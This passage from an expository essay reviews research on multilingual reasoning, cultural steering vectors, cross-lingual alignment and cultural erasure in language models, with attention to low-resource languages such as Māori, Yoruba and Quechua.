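| DeepSeek 14B | 38.3% | 41.3% | 42.3% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-8B gave about four different answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English and about six when it reasoned in Hebrew. Reasoning in the 14 other languages raised the score by an average of 5.3 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. The Qwen3 models gained less on the second set of questions, Infinity-Chat, where the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 points. Mixing languages beat the best single language in five of the eight combinations of model and question set.

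To test whether languages farther from English add more, Xu and Zhang averaged a model's hidden states over all the reasoning in a language. The distance between language ℓ and English at layer *j* is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, and they averaged this over all layers:

$$d_j(\ell, \text{en}) = 1 - \cos\big(h_j^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\text{en})}\big)$$

On NoveltyBench, this distance correlated with the distinct score at 0.72 to 0.88 across the 14 languages, so answers tended to be more varied in languages farther from English by this measure.

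GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of NoveltyBench answers only one to two points out of 100 lower than that of answers produced with English reasoning. It judged whether the answers were relevant and well written, not whether they were true. For Infinity-Chat, the paper lists the same quality scores for the three Qwen3 models in every language, probably because of a copying error, so any loss of quality there is unknown.

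### Whether varied answers come from varied concepts

This experiment measures the distance between hidden states, not between the ways two languages divide up the world. Norwegian is closely related to English and Chinese is not, yet Norwegian raised the distinct score more than Chinese did in all four models. Occitan, a small Romance language of southern France, also raised it more than French did. The models' proficiency in each language is a more likely explanation, since Chinese and French have far more text than Norwegian and Occitan. Hsieh and Lian's results for Yami also suggest that distances between languages inside a model depend partly on how much text it was trained on.

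Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on this explanation in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They had 23 open-weight models answer 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each, and compared these with answers from about three people per prompt. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. The gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model translated into more accurately. It was smallest in Basque, the only low-resource language of the 13.

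Some of the variety came from small models writing incoherent text in Japanese and Basque. But the relationship between variety and skill remained after Davey and colleagues removed the cases in which a model often wrote in the wrong language. Training a model to be helpful may narrow its answers more in the languages it knows best, though the study did not test this. The study is observational, and its models answered in the language they were using instead of translating into English, so it does not establish what happened in Xu and Zhang's experiment.

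Variety also appears where concepts hardly differ between languages. *ExpLang* (2026) collected 12 samples of reasoning for each math problem, summarized them in English and grouped similar ones. Reasoning in several languages gave an average of 1.9 more groups than reasoning in English on one set of problems and 2.56 more on another. A prime number is the same concept in English and Chinese, so the different approaches probably came from the texts available in each language or from chance.

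Xu and Zhang's test of cultural variety has a similar weakness. They gave models 282 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured how evenly the 15 answers to each were spread over the options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mixing reasoning languages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.0 to 59.0. However, a model that picked options at random would also score very high, and the score does not show whether people anywhere hold the views the model expressed. The paper describes mixing as consistently best, but Qwen3-32B scored 53.4 when it reasoned in English and was asked for a novel answer, compared with 50.4 when it mixed languages.

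Mixing languages works better than using the best single one, which is some evidence that languages lead a model to different answers and do not just add noise. Those differences could still be associations, such as which city or novel comes up first. To show different concepts, the answers would have to depend on a distinction specific to the language the model reasons in. For example, a model could answer English questions about what land means to a family, reasoning either in Māori or in English with more random word choices. If only the Māori reasoning regularly connected land with birth, as the word "whenua" does, the added variety would probably come from the concept.

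## What cultural steering can reach

The language of a question gives a model only a weak clue about the user's culture. A researcher with access to the model's hidden states can provide a stronger one by adding a steering vector for the culture while the model runs. Supporters of this method think that models contain a good deal of knowledge about other cultures that they don't use by default. If so, a vector could bring out local answers without new training, though it is less clear whether it could also bring out local concepts.

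### A vector for Turkey

Veselovsky and colleagues first measured how often models fail to adapt. They wrote questions with a local and an American answer, such as which of two names is common "here", and put them to seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Some prompts began by stating where the user lives ("I live in Turkey"), and others left the model to infer it from the language. The researchers call the difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

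$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English question, country named}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{translated question, no country})$$

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Bengali in the 8-billion-parameter Aya model. It was smaller in larger models, at 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B compared with 37 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The two kinds of prompt also differ in language, so a model that reads Bengali badly would show a gap even if it always adapted to the user's country. But the gap shrank a lot when the researchers put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the translated question. Such a word does not make the question easier to read, so most of the gap probably exists because models do not infer the user's country from the language.

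To build a vector for Turkey, the researchers ran the same questions through Gemma-2-9B with and without the sentence about living in Turkey, and subtracted the average hidden state without the sentence from the average with it. This mostly cancels the content of the questions and leaves what the sentence adds. They then added the vector at a later layer while the model answered questions that did not name a country. The table shows the percentage of local answers; guessing would give 50%.

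| Country | Language alone | Average of the other countries' vectors | Country's own vector | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

On average, a country's own vector recovered nearly half of the gain from naming the country, with results ranging from a quarter for France to almost two thirds for Russia. The gains also depended on the kind of question. Vectors built from translated prompts raised the share of local answers from 42.6% to 79.7% when the model had to pick a likely city, but only from 75.2% to 76.9% on CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. Choosing a Turkish city over an American one takes little knowledge of Turkey, so the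 city questions mainly show that the vector can change which country the model assumes.

The averaged vector contains nothing about the country it is used for. For Turkey, the researchers averaged the vectors for the other countries, and the result still raised the share of Turkish answers by almost 12 points. Because one option was always American, they tested whether the vector only pushes the model away from American answers, and found a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures. The last row of the table also suggests that the vector does more than that, since otherwise the American figure would have fallen. The information that the user is Turkish must therefore come from the language of the prompt, and the vector probably makes the model use it. Veselovsky and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

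They also used patching to find which layers the adaptation happens in. They copied the last hidden state of a Russian question, with options labeled A and B, into the English version, with options labeled 1 and 2. When the copied state came from roughly layers 23 to 30 of the model's 42, the model chose the Russian answer but labeled it 1 or 2, as in the English version. The state therefore carried the culture rather than a finished answer such as "B". Naming the country worked in the same layers and had a stronger effect.

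Naming the country in the prompt makes open-ended writing less varied. When Gemma-2-9B wrote each of 24 short stories 30 times, the average similarity between versions rose from 0.33 to 0.37 if the prompt named the country, but only to 0.34 with a steering vector. A language model judged the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues note that people from those cultures should still judge them.

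Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, found that steering can work better than naming the country in the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into features, chose the features that best predict which of 22 countries a statement is about, and combined them into one vector per country. Two judge models then compared creative writing by Gemma-2-9B. The judges rated the steered text more faithful in 48% of comparisons, and the text from prompts that named the country more faithful in 24%. Steering and naming together did better still, but for Egypt and Israel the vector alone did worse than naming the country.

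These results differ from those of Veselovsky and colleagues partly because the tests differ. A multiple-choice question has a correct local answer, whereas a judge can reward a story for containing more cultural references. Steering may be better at adding such references than at helping the model get a particular fact right.

### Pulling languages together

Developers often want a model to give the same answer in every language rather than a localized one, for example when asked what percentage of the human body is water. Cross-lingual alignment methods therefore pull a model's hidden states for different languages together, which makes knowledge learned in English available in the others. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested how this affects answers that should differ, such as which number to call in an emergency.

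The experiments used Gemma 3 12B and six languages: Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Exam questions measured how well knowledge transfers. Questions about everyday life from a test called BLEnD measured localization, with phrases such as "in Greece" removed so that only the language indicated the country. The table lists the four alignment methods and their average effect on the exam questions.

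| Method | How it pulls languages together | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| MIST | trains on instructions and responses translated into every language | +0.9 points |
| MidAlign | also trains translations to have similar hidden states at layer 24 | +2.3 points |
| CLO | trains the model to prefer a response in the language of the question | +1.9 points |
| English steering | adds the difference between English questions and their translations | +0.3 points |

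All four methods lowered accuracy on the everyday questions. CLO lowered it most, by 3.4 points, and MIST least. The models that had further training also chose American or British answers to non-English questions more often as training went on. Han and colleagues call this loss cultural erasure.

They then tested whether the local answers were gone or only suppressed. Using the method of Veselovsky and colleagues, they built a localizing vector and added it to the MIST model. At a middle layer, this raised accuracy on everyday questions from 46.9% to 48.1%, so some of the knowledge was still there. But it slightly lowered accuracy on exam questions, while the English vector did the reverse.

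The two vectors interfere with each other in the middle layers because they are closely aligned there. Adding the localizing vector changes how far a hidden state lies in the direction of the English one:

$$(h + \gamma\, v_{\text{local}}) \cdot v_{\text{English}} = h \cdot v_{\text{English}} + \gamma\, (v_{\text{local}} \cdot v_{\text{English}})$$

If the vectors are perpendicular, the last term is zero, and a push toward the local culture moves the state neither toward English nor away from it. Han and colleagues found that the vectors are nearly perpendicular in the deeper layers, most clearly around layer 28 of 48.

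Their plots of hidden states suggest why. The languages merge in the middle layers for exam questions, but only start to come together in later layers for everyday questions. The middle layers may not yet separate "asked in Greek" from "about Greece", while the deeper layers may represent the user's country independently of the language. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

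The effects on the answers are better evidence. English steering worked best at layer 20. Localizing steering worked best at layer 28, where it did not lower the exam scores. Using each vector at the layer where it worked best improved both scores and reduced the share of American or British answers by up to 4 points.

The MidAlign and CLO models responded less to steering, and the models with further training never returned to the original model's lower rate of American and British answers. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is permanently lost. But even in a model without this training, a steering vector has only part of the effect of naming the country, as the table for Turkey and the other countries shows. A better test of permanent loss would be whether the aligned models still do worse when the question names the country.

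*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* found erasure in all six languages, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) did not. That study trained models to answer more consistently across languages, then tested them on questions whose correct answers differ between English and another language. Accuracy on these questions did not fall systematically. The paper suggests that models may represent such questions differently, so that training on other questions affects them differently. This fits Han and colleagues' plots, in which the languages stayed apart for longer on everyday questions. Whether making languages agree causes erasure probably depends on the training method and the questions.

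When a user's language and culture do not match, the right answer is unclear. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) treat it as a fault if a model answers "Shakespeare" to a British user in English and "Cervantes" to the same user in Spanish. Averaged over the kinds of users they tested, their training method made answers more consistent than any prompting or steering method they compared it with. They found the inconsistency greater in languages with less text, such as Indonesian and Persian.

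Their aim conflicts with that of Han and colleagues only when the prompt does not indicate who the user is. Prompts from Māori users usually do not. Nearly all Māori speakers also speak English and live in a mostly English-speaking country, so a Māori user who writes in English gains nothing from a model that infers culture from the language of the prompt.

### Vectors for languages

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tested whether pushing a model toward a language also makes it better at questions about the places where people speak it. The task tested everyday cultural knowledge and was part of SemEval, an annual language-processing competition. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over up to 1,000 sentences in one language and subtracted the average over the other languages. They added the result to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-72B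 at layer 26 while it answered multiple-choice questions.

The system answered 86.96% of the questions correctly and came seventh of 17 teams, while the winner scored 96.78%. The prompt also named the region, so this score doesn't measure the effect of steering alone. Adding the vector raised accuracy by at most about 1.5 points for any single region and by under 0.5 points on average in any setting, and some regions lost accuracy. The best layer for steering also changed with the prompt and the task. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, which suggests the language vectors had a specific effect, but they did not reliably improve the answers.

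The choice of vectors may explain some of this. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador shared one Spanish vector, and the vector for Algeria came from Kabyle, a Berber language. A more basic problem is that the sentences came from FLORES, which has the same content in every language, so subtracting the averages leaves mostly the language and probably little of the culture.

Very little of a hidden state seems to be specific to one language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active in every one of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those also active on random strings of tokens, such as features that respond to punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five features per language remained. Removing a language's top two made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected its predictions in others. Removing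 the English features, however, changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model's English is entangled with its general concepts.

Vectors built from these features made models translate into a chosen language when the prompt did not name one. Wong and colleagues tested 12 target languages, all with far more text than Quechua, Yoruba or Māori, and did not test cultural knowledge. They found that these features have the strongest effects in later layers. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) also expects steering toward a language to work best in later layers, but warns that it can move a hidden state to the right place for the language while damaging other information in that state.

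If a few late-layer features set the output language, strengthening them should not change the information a model contains about Greece or Algeria. That would explain the small gains at SemEval.

### Facts, preferences and concepts

Suppose a New Zealander asks in English whether to sell land that her grandparents left her, and a researcher steers the model toward Māori culture. Steering might change which facts the model mentions, such as the requirement that the Māori Land Court confirm a sale of Māori freehold land. It might change the preference the model expresses, so that it recommends keeping the land. Or it might change the model's concept of land, so that it reasons from a family's tie to the place where it buries its children's placentas instead of treating the land as an asset with an owner. This change of concept might also change which facts are relevant and what the model advises.

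The evidence is strongest for changing factual answers. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of a person with two citizenships. He sampled answers from Gemma 3 12B in English, German, Spanish and Bulgarian, and built steering vectors from pairs of answers, one the model preferred in English and one it preferred in the target language. On new questions, the vectors moved the English answers closer to those in the target language in eight of nine comparisons.

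Instructing the model to answer as a person from the relevant country did as well as steering in the same comparisons and was the better method overall. It carried over better to questions about everyday situations in each culture, whereas steering depended heavily on the choice of layer and strength and risked damaging the model's other knowledge. Manev concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly a selection problem, in which the model has the local answer but gives another.

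Cultural steering works only if the model has learned the local answer. *DiSCo* (2026) tested six families of models with four-option questions and added a cue about the user's location. The models chose the locally appropriate answer in 43% to 57% of cases, and in 50% to 66% when the prompt also asked for it. The strongest prompt failed most often for the same cultures that the location cue helped least. GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemma gained almost nothing from the added instruction for the cultures with the least text. A steering vector might find something that prompting misses, but more likely the models have learned too little about these cultures.

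Steering also changes preferences, though less precisely. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along the two axes that researchers use to summarize the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company that wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They built a vector for each axis from half of 600 dilemmas and tested it on the other half.

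The vectors shifted the models' choices in the intended direction, but each also moved them along the other axis. If $\Delta d$ is the distance moved along an axis, the researchers measure this side effect as

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

The ratio of the side effect to the intended effect was between 0.72 and 0.81 for vectors alone. In Llama it fell to 0.53 when the researchers also gave the model a written profile of the country. They note that the two axes are also correlated across real countries (*r* = 0.474), so models may have learned a link that exists between these values. But if the axes are on similar scales, that correlation would lead us to expect a side effect about half the size of the intended one, which is less than the vectors alone produced. A researcher who wants a model to sound more religious may therefore also make it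 more cautious about strangers, whether or not the target culture is. The combination of profile and vector that moved Gemma's values also lowered its score on general exam questions from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used one vector per country as a baseline for matching values on six attributes. The paper says the baseline's result was weak because it used a single fixed direction, but adds that a more thorough search for directions might do better.

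No study appears to have tested whether steering changes concepts, in any of the four ways in which a concept can differ from an English one. There is also a reason to expect little. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every hidden state at a layer, so the difference between any two states stays the same:

$$(h_{\text{land}} + \alpha v) - (h_{\text{placenta}} + \alpha v) = h_{\text{land}} - h_{\text{placenta}}$$

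At that layer, "land" and "placenta" remain exactly as far apart as before, so the vector cannot join two concepts or split one. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the added vector could lead them to use a different concept, but only one the model formed in training.

The features that Khanuja and colleagues found are consistent with this limit. They respond to topics that come up when people write about a country, such as Indian cuisine and institutions, Japanese governance, or, across several Mediterranean countries, olives and olive oil. Steering toward these features makes a model write about those topics, but it need not change how the model reasons about anything else.

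To test for a change of concept, one could build a Māori vector from sentences that mention neither birth nor burial, steer a model with it, and ask several connected questions in English about inherited land. An answer that mentions burying the placenta would show only that the model had retrieved a fact. The evidence would be better if the steered model also concluded, unprompted, that a family's tie to the land continues after the family moves away or the legal title changes hands.

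### English descriptions of other cultures

The main objection to cultural steering is that a vector computed in an English-shaped space may represent a culture only as English text describes it. Khanuja and colleagues' method shows how this could happen. They built each vector from 100 statements in an existing collection and about 100 that GPT-4.1 wrote and Gemini-2.5-Pro checked. Language models also judged the steered text, so a vector could score highly by moving the text toward a description of Thailand that all these models share, even if people in Thailand would not recognize it. The features that China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand had in common mostly concerned China, as one might expect in an outsider's description.

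Such vectors also leave out the small cultures. Khanuja and colleagues kept only countries with at least 500 statements in the collection. Egypt is the only African country among the 22, and none of the 22 has many speakers of Quechua or Māori.

Some English text about a culture is written by its own members. Royal, a Māori scholar, explains mana and whenua in English, and Wole Soyinka has written about Yoruba life in English for decades. But a model learns about Yoruba or Māori life from everything written about it in English, and such writers wrote only a small part of that. The objection is strongest for concepts like mana, because the word appears more often in English text with another meaning.

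Using vectors from languages other than English may help. Schut and colleagues found that English-derived vectors steer best, but *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that vectors built from word lists in several languages worked better than English ones for languages with a medium or small amount of text. The study covered three model families and 11 languages. It steered only sentiment, and every language has positive and negative words, so the result may not hold for culture.

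Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, provide the only evidence here on Yoruba and Quechua. They ran 1,628 English sentences and their translations into 12 languages through Gemma 4 31B. Half the sentences were about African places, foods and languages, and half were about Western ones. For each language, they computed the direction from the Western to the African sentences. At layer 19, the English direction was 26 degrees from the Danish one, 51 degrees from the Quechua one and 76 degrees from the Yoruba one. A vector from the English sentences would therefore push only about a quarter as far along the Yoruba direction as a Yoruba vector of the same length.

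The angle more likely reflects how the model processes Yoruba, or mistakes in the translations, than a distinctively Yoruba view of Africa. Gemini 3 Pro translated the Yoruba sentences from the English ones, so both express the same content, and no independent person checked the translations. Results from a classifier trained on English to distinguish sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks support this explanation. On new examples at that layer, it was right for 71% of Danish and 51% of Quechua sentences, but only 26% of Yoruba ones, about what guessing would give.

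Said and Shock also steered Gemma toward Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa with vectors from English sentence pairs. Automated scoring linked the steered text to the right country 63 to 81 percentage points more often than it did text steered with random vectors. The prompts and output were in English, so a Yoruba speaker would get English text about Nigeria, which might have little to do with Yoruba life.

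Defenders of shared concepts can reply that without them speakers of small languages would benefit very little from language models. A model would learn almost no chemistry or medicine from Yoruba text alone. The evidence supports this for general knowledge. All four of Han and colleagues' alignment methods raised exam scores on average, and *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) uses a model's answers in stronger languages to improve its cultural knowledge in weaker ones. *Pak3H* (2026), a study of Urdu, describes earlier work in which training on English preferences alone improved a model in 23 languages. In another case, such training cut the share of toxic text that a small multilingual model produced from 46.8% to 3.9%. *Pak3H* also warns that these averages do not show whether a model suits culturally distinct groups with little text, and that adaptation from English often loses cultural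 nuance.

The objection and the reply concern different questions. A Yoruba speaker is better off with a concept the model learned in English when asking about the dose of a medicine, but not when asking whether to say "mọ̀" or "gbàgbọ́" in a witness statement. A model could in principle handle both kinds of question with the two vectors applied at separate layers, as Han and colleagues did. But a vector for the second kind has to come from a model that learned the distinction between the two verbs.

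### Text and models from speakers

Training a model on text written by speakers of a language can teach it things that steering cannot add. *MSQA* (2026) compared two small models on questions that people wrote separately in each language. CroissantLLM, trained on equal amounts of French and English, answered 13.10% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B, which *MSQA* lists at the same size, answered 3.57%. Both scores are low, and the models differ in more than their share of French, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the training data. It is consistent with the Japanese results, in which further training on Japanese text nearly doubled one Llama model's score on Japanese quiz questions.

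Balanced pretraining goes further than steering because it also changes which language the logit lens shows in the middle layers. But developers have to train a model from scratch, and the Japanese models' math and general exam scores depended on total training computation, regardless of language. Steering is far cheaper. Said and Shock's entire study, including its vector experiments, cost about $1,000 on one rented graphics processor.

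Too little text exists in Quechua, Yoruba and Māori to balance the English in a model's training data, so some speakers and local organizations have built smaller models instead. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days in 2018 and used it to train speech recognition. It licenses its data on condition that any use benefits Māori. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained InkubaLM from scratch in 2024 on about 1.9 billion tokens in five African languages, including Yoruba, plus some English and French. That is about a thousandth of Llama 2's training text. For Southern Quechua, researchers released QuBERT in 2022, a model that can label names and parts of speech but cannot hold a conversation.

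None of these is a general assistant, so a user who wants a medical test explained in Yoruba would still do better with a large commercial model. But the developers of these systems control what goes into them. Te Hiku Media can decide that recordings of elders matter more than translated web pages, which a company training on a web crawl is unlikely to do.

Speakers could also write the sentences used to build steering vectors, which takes much less text than training. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that a language vector built from 100 sentences was almost identical to one built from 1,000, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Culture vectors may need more, but a school or radio station could collect a few hundred sentence pairs from Māori or Quechua writers. These vectors would not depend on GPT-4.1's portrayal of the culture. They would still act on whatever the model had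 learned, so if all the Quechua in its training data was translated, even a vector from Quechua writers would mostly activate the concepts of the original texts.
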